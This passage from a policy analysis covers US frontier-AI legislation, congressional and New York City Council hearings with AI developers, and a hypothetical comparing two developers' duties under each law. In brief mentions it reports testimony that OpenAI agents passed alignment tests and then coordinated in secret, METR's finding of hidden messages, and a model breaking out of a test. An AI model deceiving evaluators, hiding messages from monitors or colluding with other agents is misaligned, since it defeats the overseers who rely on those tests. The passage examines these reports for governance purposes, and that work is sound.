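Fiefia answered that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches while Congress does nothing. The RAISE Act and SB 315 support his point, since they already contained the July bill's 72-hour deadline, its registration rule and most of its audit clause. He also objected that a three-year ban, as proposed in the June draft, was "a lifetime in AI". That objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date. But he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross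 state lines, which are the subject of H.R. 9925.

Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest protections any state has adopted. Companies would then have a common standard, the public would lose nothing, and courts could settle the few direct conflicts in the usual way. This is the most attractive position in the debate, but the industry would have to accept the strictest rule in the country on every point.

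On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would leave states more power. Under its "floor preemption", state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. She has not released the full text.

A federal floor is simple to apply when two laws differ on one number. A state that required incident reports within 48 hours would keep its deadline, and the federal 72 hours would replace California's 15 days. The comparison is harder if a state has a shorter deadline but counts fewer events as incidents. Unless the final text requires a clause-by-clause comparison or names someone to compare the laws, judges will have to decide which law is more protective overall. The industry can also fairly object that a floor would not stop a state from adding duties every year, which is what it wanted preemption to prevent.

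### After the November election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the new preemption clause, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

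She can pass the bill in the House without Obernolte, but not in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump prefers to let the industry police itself, so giving up Obernolte's support to get a stronger bill could mean no law before 2029.

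The FRONTIER Act also competes with other proposals in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Some members want developers to keep a working "kill switch", while others want federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to write and promote AI safety bills. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a law and had not agreed on whether to override state law.

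Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when the new members take office in January, so he and Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, either jointly or in competing versions.

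## Expert witnesses at hearings and their effect on legislators

Senators began questioning the heads of AI companies more than three years before anyone introduced the FRONTIER Act. From May 2023 to September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI", but Congress passed no frontier safety law afterwards. In October 2026, the New York City Council held its own hearing and subpoenaed witnesses. Both bodies heard from people who knew the technology very well, but it is hard to find a clause in any law that their testimony changed.

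### Six hearings in the Senate

The subcommittee heard 21 witnesses, according to the list in Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) |
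| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
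| Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (UC Berkeley) |

Some company heads asked for more regulation than their later lobbying would suggest. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted any new law to spare smaller companies, open-source models and small-scale research. Amodei asked for a system of testing and audits for powerful new models. Montgomery preferred "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Opponents of SB 1047 argued for the same approach a year later.

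Hartzog, a law professor, warned the senators against half measures, including transparency rules that set no real limits on companies. SB 53 is largely a law of that kind. At the last hearing, Saunders and Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for whistleblower protection and outside checks on safety.

By then the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework. Blumenthal told the witnesses that it included licenses for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, disclosure of AI use, and liability for companies whose products cause harm (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Altman may have helped get licensing into the framework, since he had proposed it first. But other witnesses also wanted a regulator, so nobody can credit the idea to him alone.

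No US state has required frontier developers to get a license, and New York's registration rule is much weaker than a licensing requirement. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill had no licensing requirement. At the last hearing, Blumenthal complained that companies always say "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation". A witness can support regulation in general without committing to any specific rule, so a legislator learns more by asking about a particular bill.

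### Did the senators get their views from industry?

Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony and identified three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were promoting American values by building it. Leach argues that witnesses offered little evidence for these ideas, and that the ideas made strict rules seem impossible or even un-American.

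Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, Blumenthal included curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

Other examples are weaker evidence that witnesses influenced senators. Leach quotes Dally saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons likewise worried about AI that served the Chinese Communist Party long before Gupta, at the fifth hearing, warned against copying China's rules. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies in private, or from the news. Leach didn't compare the senators' views before and after the testimony, so the study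 is better evidence of shared language than of influence.

Leach also overstates the industry's presence. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, but that count doesn't match the study's own list. The list has 21 people, of whom Leach classifies eight simply as technology industry, three as both industry and research, and two as formerly in the industry. Even counting all 13, the industry's share is only 62%.

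The study is more convincing about the options senators ruled out. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At their hearing, Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen. Leach concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power, which seems wrong, since he went on to propose licensing. But Blumenthal did treat a slowdown as impossible rather than unwise. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

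Leach also predicts that general-purpose AI will never live up to what companies promise. This prediction needs evidence as much as Altman's does. The claim that models only copy existing work is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw.

### New York City summons the developers

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council met as a Committee of the Whole, a hearing for all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. It had ten AI bills to consider, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). One would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and would require outside validation of certain systems before companies deploy them in the city. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines from violations they report, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher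 Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* (The Business Times). The Council was also considering a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems.

CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports the city's claim that no other government in the world had held such a hearing. That claim does not account for the Senate's six hearings.

The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, relied heavily on her power to compel witnesses. Menin said that Meta agreed to take part, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the Council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026, reprinting a CNBC report). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend even after it received a subpoena. It wrote that it wanted to work with the city, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

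Three former researchers also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because if a former employer complains that the witness has broken a confidentiality agreement, the witness can reply that the law required an answer.

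The company representatives testified under oath (dpa-AFX, 2026). Lying about a fact under oath is a crime, so a legislator has more reason to believe a sworn statement that a safety test took place. The oath does much less to deter vague answers, and it doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

### What the former researchers could know

The most quoted testimony was also the hardest to check. Coxon said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Both have worked on frontier models, but their estimates are personal judgments and add little to surveys of thousands of researchers.

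The three also described events and working practices, which the Council could investigate.

| Statement | Basis | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at these companies, and people no longer check it very carefully | Coxon's own work until September 2026 | Code review records |
| OpenAI's agents had "reasonable-looking" scores on alignment tests before they coordinated in secret | Kokotajlo's reading of OpenAI's disclosures | The scores themselves |
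| Google signed a Pentagon contract while its executives were still reviewing 25 pages of limits and oversight measures that Turner had proposed | Turner's own experience | Google's correspondence |
| Humanity will probably lose control of AI | Coxon's judgment | None in advance |

Anthropic had said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code, so Coxon's claim about who writes the code is well supported. His claim about careless checking is more worrying, but it depends on one person's account.

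Kokotajlo's example matters most for the state laws. Alignment tests are meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend. If agents can score reasonably well on them and then secretly coordinate an attack, a developer could fully follow its published framework and still miss the danger. METR's discovery of hidden messages supports Kokotajlo's claim of secrecy, and OpenAI could settle his claim about the test results by releasing the scores.

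Turner's story concerns a military contract, which the frontier laws don't cover. It is still relevant because those laws depend on companies' internal reviews, and he described a company that didn't wait for one to finish, though this is only his side of the story.

Coxon testified at Menin's request, yet he told the Council that a kill switch "may be helpful in the short term" but probably wouldn't be enough in the long run. His doubts about the kill switch deserve some extra trust because he was questioning the plans of the person who invited him. He and Kokotajlo wanted the companies to slow down work on their most advanced models.

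### How the companies answered

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She also said companies shouldn't train a model without an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reports, and concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

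Dwyer's "I don't know" was probably the most honest answer, because there is little agreement on such estimates. The rest of Dwyer's answer is weaker. The number does matter, because if a 1% risk is unacceptable, OpenAI has to show that the risk is below 1%. Menin could have asked what an extremely strong case contains, who outside the company checks it, and whether OpenAI had one for the models it was training at the time. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would need the same information.

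Menin also asked about legal liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death, and was frustrated that she didn't get a direct answer. Alice Friend of Google told the Council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That is true of the person who commits a crime with a model, but it doesn't settle whether the developer has to compensate the victims. The Council's bill on lawsuits addresses that question, while the three state laws leave it to older law. OpenAI's lobbying is more informative on this point than the testimony, since it had supported the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 earlier in 2026.

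The companies' choice of witnesses limited what the Council could learn. Lawmakers asked OpenAI's Dwyer, who heads policy development and operations, about a report that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She replied that she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Dwyer, policy staff from Google and Meta, and Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A council that wants to know about a firing or a failed safeguard should summon the person responsible for it as well as the company.

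The representatives were clearer about outside checks. Dugan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported guardrails, including third-party evaluators. Legislators elsewhere can quote this if a trade association says outside audits are unworkable, but they should first find out whether the companies would accept a mandatory evaluation that could delay a release.

### Whom legislators invite

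*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You), the largest study of congressional witnesses, covers 755,540 people who testified at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. It sorts them into 18 types by affiliation. About 25% were federal officials, 17% came from business (including agriculture and trade associations), 8% from universities and think tanks, and 2% from labor unions.

The mix of witnesses at the "Oversight of AI" hearings was very different from the long-run figures. Eleven of the 21 witnesses (52%) spoke for technology or media businesses, and another seven were at least partly academics. None of the 21 was a federal official or spoke for a labor union. The sample is tiny, and the long-run figures include hearings about federal agencies, where officials naturally dominate. Still, no federal agency told the senators how it would enforce a licensing system, though they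 heard a lot from companies and professors about what AI might do.

The committee's chair has the final say over who testifies. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing, but it can't use that right unless the majority holds a hearing. In August 2026 a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) urged the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, but the signatories had no power to require them.

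Ban and colleagues found that committees invite relatively more researchers and officials to hearings without a bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a bill. They argue that a chair who hasn't yet taken a position wants to learn, while a chair with a bill wants to build a case for it and gauge its likely effects. If they are right, experts are most likely to be useful before anyone drafts the law. Menin already had her bills and said before the hearing that "what we really need to do is pass this legislation". Testimony could not have inspired those bills, but it could still lead to amendments.

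Congress also has fewer experts of its own than it once did. In 1995 Republican leaders closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technology. Committees that had relied most on Congress's own information then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than more to replace the lost advice. This is probably because members need knowledgeable staff to find good outside experts and question them properly.

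The study also measured how much analytical language House witnesses used, by counting words associated with reasoning and information. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and citizens without an organization were among the lowest. The gap between officials and these citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. Because the measure only counts vocabulary, a witness could score well and still be wrong.

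### Do stories work as well as expertise?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment on what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly varying the message. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. The emails also stressed either international competition or ethics, which made six versions.

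The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links in the emails and registration for or attendance at a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics were as effective as those about competition.

These are relative increases. If 10% of the control group had responded, for example, the response rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories, so most offices would still not have responded.

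Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the experiment is good evidence that the content affected whether people clicked. It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because a click doesn't show that anybody changed their mind, and an aide may have done the clicking. Schiff and Schiff nonetheless call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information in a London School of Economics blog post. The control email linked to the think tank's website, which may have been less interesting than a fact sheet or an account of a wrongful arrest.

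Better-resourced legislatures responded more, and a part-time legislator with hardly any staff is less likely to open the fact sheet. Outside experts may therefore be less able to help the weakest legislatures.

A vivid story can still be good evidence, as with the Hugging Face intrusion, which investigators documented in detail. Legislators should ask whether an example is accurate and how common such cases are, just as they should with a statistic.

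### From attention to a vote or a clause

Clicks, invitations and stated opinions are only indirect evidence of how legislators vote, and even weaker evidence of what ends up in the text of a law. A more direct experiment is to give policy research to randomly chosen legislators and track what they do on the relevant bills, as the political scientist Adam Zelizer has done with state legislators. If the recipients support a bill more often than their colleagues do, the research is the likely reason.

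Surveys are easier to run but less reliable on this point. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 legislators and also studied AI bills in three states. Asking legislators which sources they value is reasonable, but a legislator explaining a vote would probably rather mention an expert than a donor. Other researchers compare when the public discusses an issue with when policymakers pay attention to it. If policymakers regularly pay attention later, the public may be leading them, but one event could also have prompted both, with the legislature reacting more slowly.

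A legislature passes only one version of a statute, so researchers cannot run an experiment to see whether testimony changed its wording. They have to compare drafts, which is much easier with a record of what each witness proposed. After a hearing on the New York AI Act, a separate bill from the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate (2026) published a report that summarizes all six panels and records each witness's feedback. The Senate wrote that these responses "may be useful in adjusting the bill", and readers can compare later versions of the bill with the report.

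The frontier laws rarely offer such a record. Even SB 53, whose findings mention hearing testimony, doesn't link it to any clause.

### What witnesses stand to gain

Hawley said that the executives who testified before his subcommittee "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He trusted the former employees more because they had less reason to give an overly favorable account. That is fair, but a former employee may have reasons to be overly negative, such as a quarrel with the company or a new career in advocacy. Academics can have interests too. Leach lists both Marcus and Bengio under industry as well as academia.

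Legislators need to know about a witness's interests, even though an interest doesn't make testimony false. At the first Senate hearing, Altman said that he held no equity in OpenAI. This was relevant, but he still ran the company whose regulation they were discussing. A committee could ask every witness for a short written statement of employment, shares, funding and legal disputes. Dugan's Wall Street Journal article ends with a disclosure of this kind, that the newspaper's owner has commercial agreements with both OpenAI and Google.

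Knowing a witness's interests also makes some statements more credible. Legislators should probably believe a company that says it can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because that admission could hurt its business, whereas anyone would expect a company to say its models are safe.

### When the experts disagree

Legislators can use a hearing to find out what a scientific dispute is about. At the New York hearing, the company representatives didn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. They differed from the former researchers mainly over whether companies could manage the danger without slowing down. Legislators can't settle such a dispute by counting the experts on each side, because the chair largely decides how many to invite.

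Separate panels make such differences harder to examine. Some courts have opposing experts testify together so that the judge can see where they disagree. If Coxon and Graham had testified together, council members could have asked both how much of Claude's code anyone at Anthropic reads, and each could have corrected the other.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Altman had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. When Menin asked why the public should accept that trade-off, Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but it was important for as many people as possible to benefit. Computer scientists can help estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear, so elected legislators have to make that judgment.

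When witnesses disagree about facts, a committee could ask both sides for predictions that it can check before the next session, such as whether another model will break out of a test within six months, or how long the developer will take to notice. If the committee publishes the answers, it could invite witnesses back because their predictions were accurate rather than because their opening statements were strong.

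## One developer and one incident under each law

Developers A and B are invented companies. A has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years. B has matched that model's abilities with only 4.8 × 10^25 operations and earns $40 million a year. Both sell worldwide and will release their models in February 2028, when all of Illinois's duties will apply.

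The comparison also assumes that SB 1047 became law as the legislature passed it, that the FRONTIER Act became law as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and that nobody has changed the thresholds. It applies each law on its own, because the FRONTIER Act would otherwise displace most of the state duties. It assumes computing costs $2 per chip-hour, so A spent about $333 million on its training run and B about $53 million.

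### What each company owes before release

| Text | Developer A's tier | What A owes before release | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer of a covered model (the only tier) | Published protocol; tests for critical harm; reasonable safeguards; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Outside: too little computing, and a training cost under $100 million |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Published framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Outside: too little computing |
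| RAISE Act, amended | Large frontier developer, if the model operates at least partly in New York | The same documents, with a more detailed framework; a disclosure statement and a fee | Outside: too little computing |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developer | The same documents as in California; a disclosure statement; a yearly audit on its own schedule | Outside: too little computing |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Notice to the Commission; documentation; tests; reduction of risks; cybersecurity | Same tier and same duties as A |
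| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer, the middle tier | Registration; framework that meets federal minimums; transparency report; a yearly audit on its own schedule | Outside: too little computing |

A can release its model without giving the public time to object, because California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a company publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. New York and Illinois copied this rule. A could announce that its model poses a serious biological risk and release it immediately, provided its own framework allowed this. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable. In the EU, the AI Office could find that A had not reduced the risk enough.

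Illinois requires a disclosure statement much like New York's, and KPMG reports that the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The state also requires A's risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare reports from many companies.

Under the FRONTIER Act, A is too small to need a licensed verifier, so its outside check covers compliance alone.

B could release an equally capable model throughout the United States without publishing anything about its risks, but in Europe it would have the same obligations as A. The European fine can reach €15 million even for a small company, so B could lose more than a third of a year's revenue, compared with about 3% for A.

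### If thieves copy A's weights

Suppose A offers its model only through its own website and keeps the weights secret. In March, thieves copy the weights, and A finds out the next day. The thieves have not yet hurt anyone.

| Text | Deadline for reporting the theft | Recipient | Greatest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | Attorney general | $33 million for a first violation, $100 million for a later one |
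| SB 53 | None yet; 15 days once the theft leads to death or injury | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, amended | None yet; 72 hours once the theft leads to death or injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | None yet; 72 hours once the theft leads to death or injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
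| EU AI Act | 5 days under the code of practice; otherwise "without undue delay" | AI Office | About $18 million, or €15 million if that is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation for each day |

A can legally keep the theft secret from all three state governments. The states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require A to report it, because the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't become one until somebody is dead or injured. The rule can therefore speed up a report only after the first death or injury.

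A may stay silent about the theft, but if it tells customers that its weights are secure, the attorney general in any of the three states could sue it for making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could also learn of the theft from A's safety staff, because SB 53 lets them report certain dangers, arguably including poor protection of a dangerous model.

If A hid the theft for 100 days after the deadline, it could owe $100 million under the FRONTIER Act. The $33 million penalty under SB 1047, a tenth of A's computing cost, is less certain, because the bill penalized only violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A late report doesn't cause a theft that already happened. The attorney general would have a better case arguing that A's weak security caused the theft, or that hiding it put the public in immediate danger.

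If the thieves took B's weights instead, only the European rules would require a report. SB 53 and SB 315 encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models, but that provision doesn't cover B, which isn't a frontier developer. Gluck notes that New York left the provision out.

### After an attack with the stolen model

In May the thieves use the model to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people. Public authorities and the victims' families consider suing A.

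California's attorney general would have had the broadest claim under SB 1047. The bill would have required reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers with significant resources, so A couldn't have defended itself just by showing that the thieves worked for a foreign intelligence agency. The attorney general could have sought damages as well as the penalty, though the bill didn't specify whether victims would receive any of the money. If A had put its model in a subsidiary with few assets to avoid liability, a court could have made the related companies pay too.

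Under the three enacted state laws, A owes a fine only if it broke a disclosure or reporting duty or its own framework. If A stated in its framework that the weights would stay on isolated machines and an engineer copied them to an ordinary server, the fine is up to $1 million in each state. The FRONTIER Act is similar, but its fines grow daily.

All five American texts leave negligence law in place, so the families could sue A for negligence. None gives victims a right to sue under the statute itself. The families would need to prove that A guarded its weights carelessly and that this led to the deaths.

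A would answer that two crimes, the theft and the attack, came between its mistake and the deaths. Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for a criminal's act if the company should have expected it, and A's own documents would help the families show this. The state laws require A to describe how it protects its unreleased weights and how it assesses catastrophic risks, so it could hardly claim that nobody had thought of a theft. The families could also ask the court to order A to produce unredacted versions of these documents.

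New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, though A could probably have made that argument without this provision.

The families might find it even harder to prove that the attackers used A's model and not B's. SB 1047 would have required A to take reasonable care to ensure that, as far as possible, people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The later laws in California, New York and Illinois don't include that duty, although it would help investigators as well as victims.

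In Europe, the Commission could fine A for inadequate cybersecurity. The families could try suing under the EU's updated product liability law, which doesn't require them to prove fault. But a manufacturer isn't liable under that law if it did not put the product on the market, and A would argue that it never supplied the thieves' copy. The families might then have to prove fault under national law.

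If the attackers had used B's model, the families could still sue B for negligence, but they would have no American framework or incident report to use as evidence, and B probably couldn't pay. At a hypothetical $5 million per death, the claims would total $1 billion, which is about 20 months of A's revenue and 25 years of B's.

### Which measure would bring in B?

B matched A's abilities with 16% as much computing, so the objection that a compute threshold misses capable models trained with little computing is correct in this case. This objection will also become more serious. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, anyone with B's resources could match A's model in about two years and eight months.

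California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Waiting to pass that law is reasonable if small companies reach dangerous abilities years after the leaders, because officials will have had warning. It is a poor plan for B, whose model is as advanced as A's and comes out in the same month.

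It is hard to tell how common companies like B are. CSIS cites estimates that put about fifteen models between the European and American thresholds. Those estimates are of the computing used in training, so they don't show how many of the fifteen were as capable as the three models above both thresholds.

A revenue test doesn't cover B either, because B earns too little. Under such a test, the same model can also be treated differently from one year to the next. If A had earned $480 million in 2027, it would have had only the lighter duties in all three states throughout 2028, even if its sales doubled in January. A revenue test is still useful for deciding how much paperwork a company can afford, since a $2 million audit would take 0.3% of A's annual revenue and 5% of B's.

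Total AI spending is a better test for a company that has raised billions and sold little. But training compute, training cost and total spending all measure what a developer puts into its models. B is efficient and scores low on all three, so swapping one for another would not bring it under the law. Spending is also harder to check than compute, because accountants must decide which salaries and buildings count as AI spending.

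Legislators could instead regulate a model based on where it came from, as New York's did in the distillation clause that Hochul removed. If B had trained its model on A's answers, that clause would have covered the model, but B's $53 million computing bill would have been too small for the company to have any duties. Officials would also need proof that B used A's answers, and B could easily hide that it had.

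A capability test is the only measure that deals directly with the objection. If officials tested both models on planning the same cyberattack, B's score would put it in the same class as A. But B would learn only after training how well it should have protected its weights. B could also test its model halfheartedly to get a low score, so somebody else should run the tests.

SB 53 makes it difficult for California to adopt such a test. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology has to favor definitions that companies can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. Companies can apply a compute threshold early and simply, and a revenue threshold meets most of the three criteria, but a capability test is hard to apply early or simply. However, the department must also aim to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and B's model is certainly one of them.

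An adjustable threshold would let officials respond as developers become more efficient, but it would leave companies less certain about next year's rules. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^25 operations would bring in B, but also any weaker model trained with the same amount of computing. In California, the legislature has to act on the department's advice, so a change would normally take effect about a year later. By then, at the rate assumed above, a given ability would need only half as much computing. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes in yearly reports that start in 2028 and 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold, which would never bring in B.

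Combining these measures is probably best. A law could use 10^25 operations as a first filter, require outside tests of every model above it, and impose the safety duties on any developer whose model proves dangerous. Revenue would then determine only how much reporting and auditing the company has to pay for. If testing cost $500,000 per model, an invented figure, testing the roughly eighteen models above the limit would cost $9 million, and B's share would be just over 1% of its revenue.

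B would have to protect its weights and report their theft, even if it didn't need a yearly audit. But a company that matched A using fewer than 10^25 operations would still not be covered, unless officials could designate individual models, as the European Commission can.
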